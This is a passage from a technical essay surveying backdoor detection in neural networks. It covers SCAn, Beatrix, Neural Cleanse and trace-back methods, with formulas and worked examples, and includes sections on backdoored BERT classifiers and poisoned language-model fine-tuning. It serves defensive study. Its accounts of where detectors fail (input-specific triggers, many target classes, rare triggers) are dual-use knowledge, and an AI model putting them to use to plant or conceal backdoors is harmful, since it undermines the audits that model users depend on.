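where D(u₁, u₂) is the Mahalanobis distance between the two centres. With 900 native and 100 triggered inputs, J is about 90 times the squared distance. The infected class goes unnoticed if its two centres nearly coincide, or if many other classes have a J as high as its own. A clean class can also raise a false alarm because its pictures really do form two groups.

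### The two groups have nearly the same centre

The test fails when the infected class has an ordinary J, which can happen when triggers are input-specific. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested two backdoors of this kind. In the input-aware backdoor, a second network computes a trigger for each picture, and a trigger made for one picture rarely works on another. On GTSRB, the backdoored network still classified 96.1 percent of pictures correctly when they carried a trigger made for a different picture. The invisible backdoor adds faint noise that differs from picture to picture.

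The table compares SCAn with Beatrix, the detector that the paper proposes. The counts follow from the reported recall and precision.

| Backdoor and dataset | Infected classes | Found by SCAn | False alarms, SCAn | F1, SCAn | Found by Beatrix | False alarms, Beatrix | F1, Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, GTSRB | 43 | 19 | 41 | 36.9% | 41 | 6 | 91.1% |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 47.1% | 10 | 2 | 90.9% |
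| Invisible, ImageNet | 20 | 8 | 3 | 51.6% | 17 | 0 | 91.9% |

The same program had detected 165 of 172 infected classes on GTSRB when the triggers were fixed, with six false alarms. The drop on GTSRB is too large to be due to chance, but the other two tests are small. On CIFAR-10, one more detection would have raised SCAn's recall by ten percentage points.

Which rows matter also depends on who trained the classifier. The input-aware attack trains the trigger network together with the classifier, so the attacker has to control the training. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for an attacker who can only alter data. A company that trained its own classifier therefore has less reason to worry about the first two rows. The ImageNet result still applies to that company, because the invisible backdoor uses a trigger network trained beforehand and an attacker can plant it with poisoned pictures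 alone.

SCAn did poorly online as well. On GTSRB, it caught 83.3 percent of input-aware triggered pictures, but its precision was only 68.7 percent. With 2,000 triggered and 2,000 benign pictures, that means about 760 false alarms. A target class of average size would contain only about 47 of the benign pictures, so SCAn must have reported several clean classes too. On CIFAR-10, it caught 28.6 percent of the triggered pictures.

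*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* attributes the failure to the lack of a gap between the centres. In its plot of the target class of a CIFAR-10 network on two principal components, triggered and native pictures formed separate groups under a fixed trigger but mixed under an input-aware one. This fits how the input-aware backdoor works, because the network has to respond to the match between a trigger and its picture, so the trigger alone can't dominate the representation. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists input-specific triggers among those that may leave no strong clusters or spectral signatures.

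Another experiment in the paper suggests that this explanation is incomplete. It divided each class into two groups as Beatrix does, but compared the groups by Mahalanobis distance, which depends on their centres. This version found 33 of the 43 infected classes on GTSRB and one of ten on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the centres therefore usually differed once the groups were properly divided, so SCAn's splitting loop may have been the weaker part of the method. The CIFAR-10 result fits the explanation that the centres nearly coincide.

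Fixed triggers seem less able to hide the gap. Tang and colleagues searched automatically for a trigger that would lower J* for the target class on GTSRB, but J* had not fallen meaningfully after 10,000 rounds. The search used one method on one dataset, so it doesn't rule out such a trigger.

### How Beatrix finds a difference without a gap

Beatrix looks at how the network's activations occur together. An image network typically has many channels, each of which computes a number for every position in the picture. Let v be the table of these numbers, with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

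G = vvᵀ.

To get the entry for two channels, Beatrix multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products. The entry is large if both channels respond strongly at the same positions.

Suppose there are two channels and two positions. In one picture, both channels have the values (2, 0). In another, the first channel has (2, 0) and the second has (0, 2). Each channel averages 1 in both pictures, so a network that averages over positions before its last layer gives the two pictures the same representation. But the Gram entry for the pair of channels is 4 in the first picture and 0 in the second.

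The same idea works for whole groups of inputs. If a group's representations have centre u and covariance S, the average of its Gram matrices is

uuᵀ + S.

Two groups with the same centre therefore still differ on average if their covariances differ. J can't use this difference because SCAn assumes that both groups have the same covariance.

Beatrix also computes Gram matrices of higher order. For order p, it raises each activation to the power p before multiplying, then takes the p-th root of each resulting entry. This gives more weight to strong activations. If a channel has the values 3 and 1, the 3 contributes 90 percent of the channel's own entry at order 1 and 99 percent at order 2, before the root is taken. In the paper's experiments, results hardly improved beyond order 4, so its comparisons used orders 1 to 4. With 512 channels, that makes 525,312 numbers per picture, leaving out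 the duplicate entries in each symmetric matrix.

No examiner has enough clean pictures to estimate a covariance matrix for so many numbers. Beatrix therefore treats each one separately. From 30 clean pictures of a class, it computes the median and the MAD of each number and accepts any value within ten MADs of the median. A value above the upper limit adds its relative excess,

(value − upper limit) / upper limit,

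to the picture's score, and a value below the lower limit counts in the corresponding way. The final score is the average over all the numbers.

To set the threshold, the examiner repeatedly holds out some of the clean pictures and scores them against the rest. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of these scores, about 5 percent of benign inputs will raise an alarm. The operator of a live service can stop here and judge each picture by its score.

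For an offline test of a class, Beatrix divides the pictures into those above and those below the threshold and checks whether the two groups have the same distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar inputs are within each group and across groups:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ come from one group, y and y′ from the other, and the kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−β‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

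For example, one group might have the values −1 and 1 and the other −3 and 3. Both have a mean of 0, so comparing their means shows no difference. With β = 1, and counting each value as a pair with itself, the average similarity is 0.509 within the first group, 0.500 within the second and 0.009 between the two. MMD² is therefore about 0.99, compared with 0 for two identical groups.

Beatrix uses a regularised version of MMD², with two penalty terms that help when the groups are small or unequal in size. It then converts each class's result as SCAn converts J into J*, and uses the same threshold.

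Most parts of this procedure seem to matter. When the paper replaced medians and MADs with means and variances, F1 fell from 91.1 to 86.6 percent on GTSRB and from 90.9 to 62.5 percent on CIFAR-10. With Mahalanobis distance in place of MMD, F1 was 75.0 percent on GTSRB and 15.4 percent on CIFAR-10. But Beatrix caught as few as 14.0 percent of triggered inputs, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, when CIFAR-10 networks were trained specifically to defeat it, although those networks also lost much of their accuracy.

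### Many classes are infected

If an attacker plants several backdoors with different target classes, J may be high for many classes while J* is high for none. SCAn uses the median class as its example of a clean class, which stops working when about half the classes are infected.

Suppose seven classes have J values of 2, 3, 3, 4, 47, 48 and 49, and the last three are infected. The median is 4 and the MAD is 2, so the infected classes have a J* of about 15. That is still above the threshold, but it is about half the 29.7 in the earlier example, where the only infected class had a J of 48. If a fourth class is infected and the values are 2, 3, 3, 46, 47, 48 and 49, the median becomes 46 and the MAD becomes 3. All four infected classes then have a J* below 1. The three clean classes have a J* of almost 10 if the direction of the difference is ignored, so a program that ignores it would report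 them and miss the four infected classes.

Tang and colleagues tested networks with several triggers, each with its own target class. On GTSRB, with clean data equal to 1 percent of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected classes at eight triggers. Eight of 43 classes is less than a fifth, so the median should still have been that of a clean class. Using more clean data restored detection, which suggests that the misses came from errors in the estimated covariance. A clean set of about 390 images leaves at least 122 of the 512 dimensions with no estimated variance, and more triggers create more gaps that may lie partly in those dimensions.

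SCAn could handle 21 infected classes out of 43 when it had clean data equal to 18 percent of the dataset. That is about 7,000 pictures, which is a lot of clean data to require from someone who doesn't trust the source of their data.

Infecting many classes also damaged the network. When more than half the classes on ImageNet were targets, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.3 to 71.1 percent, and the share of triggered pictures that received the attacker's label fell from 99.3 to 58.4 percent. Tang and colleagues argue that such an attack might be noticed. That depends on whether the examiner knows what accuracy to expect. Someone training a network on a new dataset has no earlier figure to compare against, and a trigger that works 58 percent of the time is still dangerous.

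The most extreme case is an all-to-all backdoor, which infects every class by moving triggered inputs from each class to the next. Beatrix's comparison with the median fails here too, so *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* looked at the regularised MMD before conversion. It was much larger for most classes in the all-to-all networks than for clean classes in networks with one target.

An examiner could likewise compare J with a reference from outside the suspect data. This could be a network trained on trusted data for the same task, though few examiners will have one, or the simulation of clean classes suggested earlier. Neither reference depends on how many of the suspect classes are infected.

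### Two or three classes

A task with very few classes causes a similar problem even with a single backdoor, because there are too few J values to compare. With two classes, J* can never exceed the threshold. With three, the median is the middle J, and the MAD is the smaller of the gaps on either side of it. SCAn then reports the highest class only if the upper gap is at least about 11 times the lower one.

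If the two clean classes have J values of 3 and 5 and the infected class has a J of 20, the median is 5 and the other two values are 2 and 15 away from it. This gives the infected class a J* of 5.1, and SCAn doesn't report it. If the second clean class had a J of 4 instead, the infected class's J* would be 10.8 and SCAn would report it. The infected class has the same J in both cases, so the result depends on how close the clean classes' J values are to each other.

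In their experiment with dogs and fish, Tang and colleagues added 70 altered pictures to the dog class and found that its J was far higher than the fish class's. This shows that J responded to the altered pictures. But an examiner can't judge from a difference between two classes alone how large a difference is suspicious, since one class may be larger or more varied than the other. Simulated clean classes would help here too.

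### A clean class has real subgroups

SCAn sometimes reports a class that turns out to contain two sensible groups of pictures, with no trigger in either. The MegaFace classes that mix baby and adult photographs are a mild example, since their J* was raised but stayed well below that of the infected classes. Tang and colleagues suggest that SCAn could help find such difficult classes for testing a network.

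The formula for J shows why larger classes could be a more serious problem. Suppose that a clean class has 450 photographs taken by day and 450 taken at night, and that the centres of the two groups are three standard deviations apart. This gap contributes 450 × 450 / 900 × 3² = 2,025 to J. In an infected class with 900 native and 50 triggered inputs, whose centres are six standard deviations apart, the gap contributes about 1,705. The clean class would look more suspicious, although its gap is half as wide.

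MegaFace can't produce this effect because its classes average about six photographs. Three baby and three adult pictures at the same distance would contribute only 13.5. The infected classes may have been much larger. Tang and colleagues write that they added triggered pictures equal to 2 percent of each training set, which would be about 80,000 on MegaFace. By the earlier estimate, a clean class of that size would have a J above 51,000 from its size alone. The wide margin between the baby-and-adult classes and the infected ones is therefore weak evidence that SCAn can distinguish natural subgroups from triggered ones.

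The clean set can help distinguish a natural division from an attack. If clean pictures of the class appear in both groups, the division is probably natural. A clean set containing 1 percent of GTSRB has about nine pictures per class. If a class consists of two equal natural subgroups, the chance that all nine come from the same one is 1 in 256. The check is much weaker for uneven subgroups. If only a tenth of the pictures were taken at night, all nine clean pictures would be daytime ones 39 percent of the time, and the night group would look like an attack. The examiner would then have to look at the pictures.

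*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested a related problem by randomly changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of clean pictures. Beatrix still identified the infected class when all 30 clean pictures for each class were altered. These random changes make a class more varied but don't split it into two groups, so the test doesn't show how Beatrix would handle a class containing both day and night photographs.

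### Newer detectors for single inputs

Several of these failures arise because SCAn compares whole classes. Some newer detectors judge each input separately by making small changes to the network or the input and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) detects triggered inputs by changing the network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them, multiply them by a learned factor γ and add a learned constant β. The detector makes several altered copies of the network by multiplying γ and β by a factor such as 1.5, starting with layers near the end and including more layers in each copy. For each input, it averages the copies' confidence in the label that the original network gave. If the average is above a threshold, it treats the input as triggered.

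As more layers were altered in three backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, one of which had a backdoor with input-specific triggers, confidence stayed nearly constant for triggered pictures but fell for benign ones. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at almost the same rate for both kinds of picture. Hou and colleagues report that their method was effective against 13 attacks.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, making the numbers in a layer large enough pushes every input into the target class. A triggered input already has that label, so its prediction doesn't change. A genuine speed-limit sign also has the target label already, so if the theorem describes practice well, many false alarms should come from inputs that really belong to the target class. The theorem applies only to networks with a single target class, and it assumes that a layer's outputs follow a mixture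 of Gaussians.

An earlier detector, SCALE-UP, multiplies the picture's pixel values instead of the network's parameters. Pixel values can't exceed 255, which causes two kinds of error. A benign picture with only black and white pixels doesn't change, so its prediction stays the same and it looks triggered. A picture with a white square as its trigger may turn white all over, so the trigger disappears. Multiplying the parameters avoids both errors because they have no upper limit.

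Yang and colleagues describe two other approaches. One switches off random parts of the network (dropout) and looks for inputs whose predictions shift unusually. The other changes training to strengthen backdoor-related activations, which makes them easier to detect. Their own 2026 detector, described earlier, is closer to SCAn because it also works on representations, but it doesn't need a Gaussian model.

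Results for such detectors don't always carry over to new settings. When Abad and colleagues reran 16 defences, SCALE-UP and Spectral Signatures often preserved accuracy on CIFAR-100 but left the backdoor working. On the full ImageNet dataset, only Metasift, which screens data before training, removed backdoors reliably without ruining the network's accuracy. In the 183 papers they surveyed, only about 58 percent of the proposed defences had been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

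Detection may also not be enough for some uses. Ahlers and colleagues point out that a car can't ignore a road sign just because a detector flagged it. Their repair method subtracts the trigger's shift, as described earlier. If the trigger is unknown, they estimate the shift from a set of triggered pictures and a separate set of clean ones. They also blur or otherwise degrade the triggered pictures, assuming this weakens the trigger more than the rest of the image. A detector like SCAn could supply the triggered set, but only if its suspect group consists of triggered pictures.

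The best layer for the repair depended mainly on the kind of backdoor and much less on the dataset or network. For a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture, subtraction worked best at the third of five depths and poorly at the first two. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't be sure in advance which layer to use.

### Speech and text

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn only on images, though they thought it might extend to other data such as program code. Related tests have produced some results on speech and text. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested its detector on a network that recognises ten spoken commands, using a 0.05-second noise as the trigger. Beatrix identified the infected command and detected 77.5 percent of triggered recordings at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

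For text, the paper used BERT, a language model, trained to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. One backdoor trigger replaced letters with similar-looking characters, and the other added a sentence that a language model wrote to suit each comment. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, Beatrix detected 89.8 percent of comments with the first trigger and 75.2 percent with the second. If one comment in 100 contained the first trigger, only about 15 percent of the flagged comments would actually contain it. Because the task has two classes, the paper tested single comments and left out the comparison between classes.

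These BERT models still assign labels from a fixed list. A model that generates text gives open-ended answers, so an examiner would first have to decide which answers count as the same class. It is also doubtful that these classes would share a covariance, as it was for a filter of toxic comments. Researchers have still applied methods related to SCAn to such models. For example, the study of speech language models mentioned earlier used Activation Clustering.

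Defences that examine a model's parameters have been easier to apply to different kinds of data. Abad and colleagues counted 20 defences that work on more than one kind, such as images and text. Fourteen use the model's parameters and only three use its representations.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) takes this approach with the language models GPT-2, Qwen and SmolLM2. It looks for traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The test scores each part of the model that it scans, and flags the model if the highest score exceeds every score from a separate group of clean models. It flagged every backdoored model in the paper.

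Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded the threshold by 5 and 6 percent, so the paper recommends a normalised version of the score. The weakest backdoored Qwen model scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which came from a single clean model.

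## Why the test needs triggered inputs

Tang and colleagues list, as one of SCAn's limitations, that it needs triggered inputs to identify an infected class. More clean data or a better splitting loop would not remove this limitation, because J measures the gap between two groups of inputs, and one group has to consist of triggered inputs.

A network with the yellow-note backdoor stores its response to the note in its weights, but that response affects a representation only when the network processes a picture with a note on it. If the examiner has no such picture, the pool labelled "speed limit" contains only speed-limit signs, and their representations form one group, like those of any clean class.

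### How J grows with the number of triggered inputs

The appendix to *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* derives the formula for J given earlier. Suppose the loop has correctly separated n₁ native inputs, centred at u₁, from n₂ triggered inputs, centred at u₂. Let N be their total number and D the Mahalanobis distance between the two centres. The centre of the whole class is

u₀ = (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂) / N.

A native input has the representation u₁ + e, where e is its variation. It differs from its own group's centre by e, and from the centre of the whole class by

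u₁ + e − (n₁/N)u₁ − (n₂/N)u₂ = (n₂/N)(u₁ − u₂) + e.

The appendix has a plus sign before (n₂/N)u₂ in this step, but the next line is correct, so the error doesn't affect the result.

J adds up the squared distances from u₀ and subtracts the squared distances from the group centres. For one native input, this leaves (n₂/N)²D² plus a term proportional to e. The terms with e cancel when added over the whole group if u₁ is the average of its inputs. The native inputs therefore contribute n₁(n₂/N)²D² to J, and by the same steps the triggered inputs contribute n₂(n₁/N)²D². Together,

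J = n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂)/N² × D² = (n₁n₂/N) × D².

If n₂ is 0, the formula multiplies D² by zero, so this value of J is 0 even if the backdoor works every time and D is large. J is also 0 if n₁ is 0, because a label that receives only triggered inputs forms a single group too. In live use, each pool contains clean pictures, so n₁ is not 0.

By the earlier estimate, splitting a clean class along one arbitrary direction gives a J of about 0.64 per picture, and triggered inputs have to produce more than that to stand out. The table compares the J from such a split with the J from triggered inputs, for 1,000 native inputs and a gap of D = 4. The figures are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

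| Triggered inputs | J from separating the two groups correctly | J from splitting a clean class of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 640 |
| 1 | 16 | 640 |
| 10 | 158 | 640 |
| 50 | 762 | 670 |
| 200 | 2,667 | 760 |

Both columns leave out the roughly 511 that the other dimensions of a 512-number representation add to J in either case. The correct split overtakes the arbitrary one at 44 triggered inputs. That threshold would be 248 with a gap of 2 standard deviations and 11 with a gap of 8. It also grows in proportion to the size of the class, so a class of 5,000 native inputs would need 217 triggered ones at a gap of 4. At that gap, the correct split overtakes the arbitrary one when triggered inputs make up more than about 4 percent of the pool.

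Passing this point doesn't guarantee that the loop finds the right groups. With 50 triggered inputs and a gap of 4, the loop moves away from the correct split even if it starts there. The boundary starts halfway between the centres and puts about 23 native inputs in the triggered group. These shift that group's centre towards the native one, which moves the boundary and brings in more native inputs. Along the line joining the centres, the loop stops with all 50 triggered inputs in a group with about 286 native ones. J is then about 990, higher than for the correct split, so the test may well report the class. But an examiner who removed the suspect group would lose more than a quarter of the genuine speed-limit signs. With 200 triggered inputs, the loop stops close to the correct split, with about 197 triggered and 31 native inputs in the suspect group.

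The figure of 44 may also be too low. With 1,000 inputs in 512 dimensions, some directions will by chance have much more spread than average. If a loop found the widest of them, a clean class could score about three times what the table assumes, and a class would then need well over 100 triggered inputs to exceed that score.

### Fifty inputs before a reliable alarm

For live inputs, Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered inputs before it can reliably detect further ones. They don't explain how they got this figure. Its closeness to 44 is a coincidence, because by the end of their online test on GTSRB, an average class would have held about 70 native inputs, not 1,000. With 70 native inputs, the correct split overtakes the arbitrary one at only four triggered inputs.

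Four would still be too few for an alarm, because J also varies by chance between clean classes. If representations are exactly Gaussian and every class has 70 native inputs, J has a standard deviation of about 33. For J* to pass e², J must be about 240 above the median, which requires 25 triggered inputs at a gap of 4, or 50 at a gap of about 3.1. The published estimate is therefore plausible for small pools, but an operator can't apply it to every pool size.

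*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* calls the need for 50 triggered inputs a severe drawback where security is critical. An intruder could get past an authentication system dozens of times before SCAn detected anything. The objection is strong here because one successful entry may be all the intruder wants. Delay does less harm if the operator keeps records and can reverse decisions. Once the loop has enough triggered inputs to separate them, it also puts the earlier ones in the suspect group, so the operator knows which past decisions to check.

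The 50 inputs also have to be in the same pool. SCAn tests each label separately, so 50 triggered inputs spread evenly over ten target classes would put only five in each pool. A fleet of cars might encounter 50 stop signs with notes, but if each car kept its own pool, each might see only one or two. The manufacturer would have to collect the representations centrally.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem when triggered inputs are rare. If one in 1,000 inputs labelled "speed limit" carries a note, triggered inputs remain about 0.1 percent of the pool however long the operator waits. At a gap of 4, the correct split becomes better than an arbitrary one only when that share reaches 4 percent. An operator could test a shorter period instead, in case the triggered inputs arrived close together, but a smaller pool makes the statistics less certain.

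A month without an alarm may therefore mean that the network has no backdoor, that nobody used the backdoor, or that somebody used it too rarely for SCAn to detect. The result describes that month's inputs, which contain no evidence of a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

### When the examiner has the training data

An audit of a training set gives SCAn the triggered inputs it needs if the backdoor entered through the training data and the examiner has that data. Yang and colleagues make the same two assumptions for their newer detector, and also assume that the examiner controls the training.

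The set may still contain too few triggered pictures. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reached a success rate of 86.3 percent with 115 poisoned pictures. In a class with 5,000 native pictures, that is about half the 217 the test needs at a gap of 4.

A larger number of triggered pictures doesn't guarantee detection either. In the CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, SCAn missed 500 triggered pictures among 5,000 native ones. A correct split at a gap of 4 would have given a J of about 7,300, compared with about 3,500 from an arbitrary split of a clean class that size. The failure must therefore have had a cause other than too few triggered pictures, such as a narrower gap, a bad split or a poor estimate of the covariance.

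Some companies keep only part of their training data. A random sample preserves the share of triggered pictures but reduces their number. Suppose each class has 900 native pictures and one class also has 200 triggered ones at a gap of 4. If J varies between clean classes as the Gaussian model predicts and the loop splits the class correctly, J* is about 47. In a random tenth of the data, with 90 native and 20 triggered pictures in that class, J* falls to about 6, which is below the threshold of 7.39, so SCAn would miss the class.

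Selective data loss can be worse. If all the triggered pictures came from one volunteer and the company deleted that volunteer's files after training, the remaining data would look clean. The network would still have the backdoor, because deleting files doesn't change the trained weights.

Public datasets can change too. VGGFace, a collection of face photographs, originally listed 1,000 pictures for each of 2,622 people, but *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* reports that about half the links no longer worked. Someone who downloads such a dataset today to audit an older network will not get all the data that trained it.

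The timing of the audit also matters. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker may break into a server after somebody has checked the training data but before training begins. A clean result then doesn't apply to the data the network learned from. An examiner can guard against this by testing a stored copy of the exact data used in training, if that copy is secure.

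### When the examiner has only the model

Someone who downloads a finished network usually has no triggered input. Many developers download finished networks because training one often requires more data and computing power than they have, according to *DeBackdoor* (2025).

Even the complete training set may contain no triggered pictures. *DeBackdoor* notes that an attacker can also introduce a backdoor by changing the training algorithm or adjusting the model's parameters directly. The same problem arises when a developer downloads a network and trains it further on their own data. The developer can audit that data, but if the network already had the backdoor, none of the pictures needs to carry the trigger.

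If an examiner runs SCAn on such a network with only clean pictures, they should expect a negative result whether or not the network has a backdoor. A backdoored network passes the test as often as a clean one, so if the examiner thought there was a 5 percent chance of a backdoor before the test, the chance is still 5 percent afterwards. A positive result would also be uninformative, because any alarm is false when the data contain no triggered inputs.

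A negative result from a complete training set is some evidence that the set is clean, and its strength depends on how often SCAn misses an infected class. In the 2026 tests of Yang and colleagues, it missed 13 of 30. If that rate applied here and clean training sets never caused an alarm, a negative result would reduce the chance that the set is infected from 5 percent to about 2.2 percent. If SCAn missed only one infected set in 20, the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent. An examiner can't know which miss rate applies to their case, because the attacks in an experiment are not a random sample of those they might face.

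A report of a negative result should therefore state which data the examiner tested and how those data relate to the network's training. If SCAn finds no infected class in the complete training set, the result bears on whether that set was poisoned, but the same result on 5,000 clean test pictures gives no information about whether the network has a backdoor, because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

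### Starting from a known incident

Sometimes the first sign of a backdoor is an accident or a break-in. The examiner then has at least one input that is probably triggered, and the wrong label the model gave it. Shan and colleagues developed a method for tracing such an incident to the training data that caused it. The method requires the model, the training procedure and the full training set, but no information about the type of attack.

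The method searches for groups of pictures, because a backdoor usually depends on many poisoned pictures and removing one has little effect. For each training picture x, it computes the gradient

∇θ ℓ(F(x), NULL),

where θ stands for the weights of the last layer, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and NULL is an answer that gives every class the same probability. The gradient describes how the weights would have to change for the network to stop recognising the picture. A version of k-means then divides all the training pictures into two clusters according to their gradients.

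To test whether a cluster is responsible for the wrong label, the method trains the network a little further so that it outputs NULL for the pictures in that cluster but still classifies the others correctly. It then runs the altered network on the input from the incident. If the network's confidence in the wrong label hasn't dropped, the cluster wasn't responsible, and the method discards it. The method then divides the remaining pictures again and repeats the test until it can't discard any more.

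The difference between innocent and poisoned clusters was large in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The original network's average loss for the wrong label was 0.09, a probability of about 91 percent. The loss fell to 0.02 (about 98 percent) after the network forgot an innocent cluster, and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1 percent) after it forgot a poisoned one.

In the same setting, the method found 98.9 percent of the poisoned pictures with a precision of 99.5 percent, in about 11 minutes. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, recall was at least 96.8 percent and precision at least 98.4 percent. But for the standard image backdoors in these tests, triggered pictures made up 10 percent of the training set. That is several times the share in most of the SCAn experiments, so the results are weaker evidence about rare triggers.

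Shan and colleagues also tested the source-specific backdoors that SCAn was designed to detect, and precision and recall fell by less than four percentage points. They write that triggered and native pictures could not be separated in the network's representations but could be separated in the gradients, because the gradients measure each picture's effect on the weights.

A difference in representations may instead explain the result. If the last layer is a single linear layer, the gradient for its weights is the outer product of the representation R(x) and the class probabilities minus the equal probabilities in NULL. Two pictures that the network confidently gives the same label have almost the same class probabilities, so their gradients can differ substantially only if their representations do. The result is therefore indirect evidence for the gap in the representations that SCAn relies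 on.

SCAn can examine a training set before any incident occurs, but it needs enough triggered pictures in one class to raise J. The tracing method needs only one triggered input from outside the training set, but someone has to notice the incident and recognise the label as wrong. Both methods need the poisoned training data. Shan and colleagues exclude attacks that change the model's parameters directly, so their tracing method can't help someone who has only a downloaded network and one suspicious picture.

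A wrong label doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since networks also make ordinary mistakes, and attackers can cause errors in a clean network by making small changes to a picture. Forgetting either cluster usually changes such an error, so if the method can't discard either one in the first round, it rules out poisoning as the cause. It was right in all 2,500 test cases of this kind, 2,000 of them deliberate attacks and 500 ordinary mistakes.

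The method looks only for the data behind the incident, so it may not find a second, unrelated backdoor in the same network. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might stage an incident to frame an innocent data supplier. They recommend reliable records of where the data came from and a human check before anyone assigns blame. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that this method and a related one, GAS, performed worse when the training data were unbalanced.

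That paper also covers a case in which no examiner has the training data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only their updates to a central server. In the proposed method, the server stores some of these updates and intermediate versions of the model, then uses them after an incident to identify the participants who caused it. A known triggered input can therefore be useful even without the training data, if someone has kept a record of the training.

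*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. The examiner starts from a prompt that produces the unwanted behaviour and looks for the fine-tuning examples responsible. In an experiment with 5,000 examples, about 250 of them poisoned, the proposed method identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100 percent precision. Other methods based on gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. Shan and colleagues' good results with gradients on images may therefore not carry over to text.

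An examiner with a few captured inputs but no training data can use *BEAGLE*. Given a backdoored model and some inputs that probably carry the trigger, it separates each input into a clean picture and a trigger. It then groups attacks of the same type and uses what they have in common to build a scanner for other models. With ten triggered inputs per attack, these scanners were about 90 percent accurate on models not used to build them. The accuracy of existing scanners fell from over 90 percent to below 55 percent on types of attack they weren't designed for. Ten inputs would usually be too few for SCAn, but *BEAGLE* can use them because somebody has already identified them as suspicious.

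## What can be done without triggered inputs

Someone who has downloaded a street-sign classifier and has a few hundred clean photographs can't use SCAn, because none of the photographs carries the trigger. But the network's weights still contain the backdoor, so they can search for a change to the input that acts as a trigger, or check whether the last layer favours one class too strongly.

### Searching for the smallest pattern

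With a backdoor, a sticker covering only 16 pixels can make the network classify any sign as a speed-limit sign. Without one, a single pattern that does this to every other sign usually has to cover much more of the picture. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this difference to find the backdoor's target class.

For each label t, the examiner searches for a mask m and a set of colours Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered picture is

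x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

A pixel keeps its own colour where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. Over the clean pictures, the search minimises

ℓ(t, F(x′)) + λ|m|.

The loss ℓ is large when the network doesn't give x′ the label t, and |m|, the sum of the mask's values, measures the size of the pattern. Wang and colleagues adjust the factor λ, which sets the balance between the two, during the search so that the pattern makes the network give more than 99 percent of the clean pictures the label t.

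The search gives one pattern size per label, so 43 for the street signs. The examiner converts each size into a score the way SCAn turns J into J*, but here a small pattern is suspicious. Neural Cleanse reports a label if its pattern is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks with between 10 and 2,622 classes, and their clean counterparts. The highest score was above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean one. On GTSRB, the trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels (size 16), and the reconstructed pattern appeared in the same place with a size of 14.7.

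A threshold of 2 is low. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of clean labels would lie that far below the median. In a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 faces, Neural Cleanse found the target label but also reported 23 clean labels, or 1.8 percent of the total.

Because the method relies on size, it can miss large triggers. On GTSRB, white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19 percent of the image, no longer stood out from the patterns for clean labels. Detection also became unreliable with more than eight target classes out of 43. In that test, every infected label still had a smaller pattern than every clean label, so only the outlier rule had failed. An examiner who looked at the patterns could still have noticed the backdoors.

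The reconstruction can also help repair the network. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data, added the reconstructed pattern to a fifth of those pictures without changing their labels, and trained the network on the whole sample for one more pass. On GTSRB, the success rate of the original trigger fell from 97.4 to 0.1 percent, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.5 to 92.9 percent.

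### Why source-specific triggers escape the search

The search would not return a yellow note that works only on stop signs. For the label "speed limit", it uses clean pictures of all the other signs, and only about one in 42 of these is a stop sign if the classes are equally large. The pattern has to make the network classify 99 percent of the pictures as speed-limit signs, so it must also work on yield signs and no-entry signs. That takes about as many pixels as it would for a clean label, so the target class doesn't stand out. In the 2021 comparison with SCAn, a threshold that caught 95 percent of the target classes of source-specific GTSRB backdoors also flagged 95.3 percent of the clean classes.

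Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of source and target class. The search from "stop" to "speed limit" uses only stop signs, so the note is again a small solution. They tried this on one MNIST network with a backdoor for a single pair, and it worked.

For GTSRB, testing all the pairs would take 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. In a later test, Neural Cleanse took about 70 minutes for the 43 labels of a GTSRB network. At that speed, all the pairs would take about two days. Wang and colleagues expect that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the computation, but they left this for future work.

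Testing 1,806 pairs also creates more chances for false alarms. If 2.3 percent of clean pairs scored above 2, each network would produce about 41 false alarms. Some pairs are naturally close. A small pattern may make any network classify a 30 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, because the two signs differ in one digit.

### Reconstructing the shift instead of the pattern

Searching over pixels works best when the trigger is a compact patch. Faint warps and input-specific triggers have no single small pattern to find, but they still have to move representations into the target class. Iwahana and colleagues therefore search over representations. For each class k, they use the calculation described earlier to find the smallest shift s that moves all the clean representations into that class.

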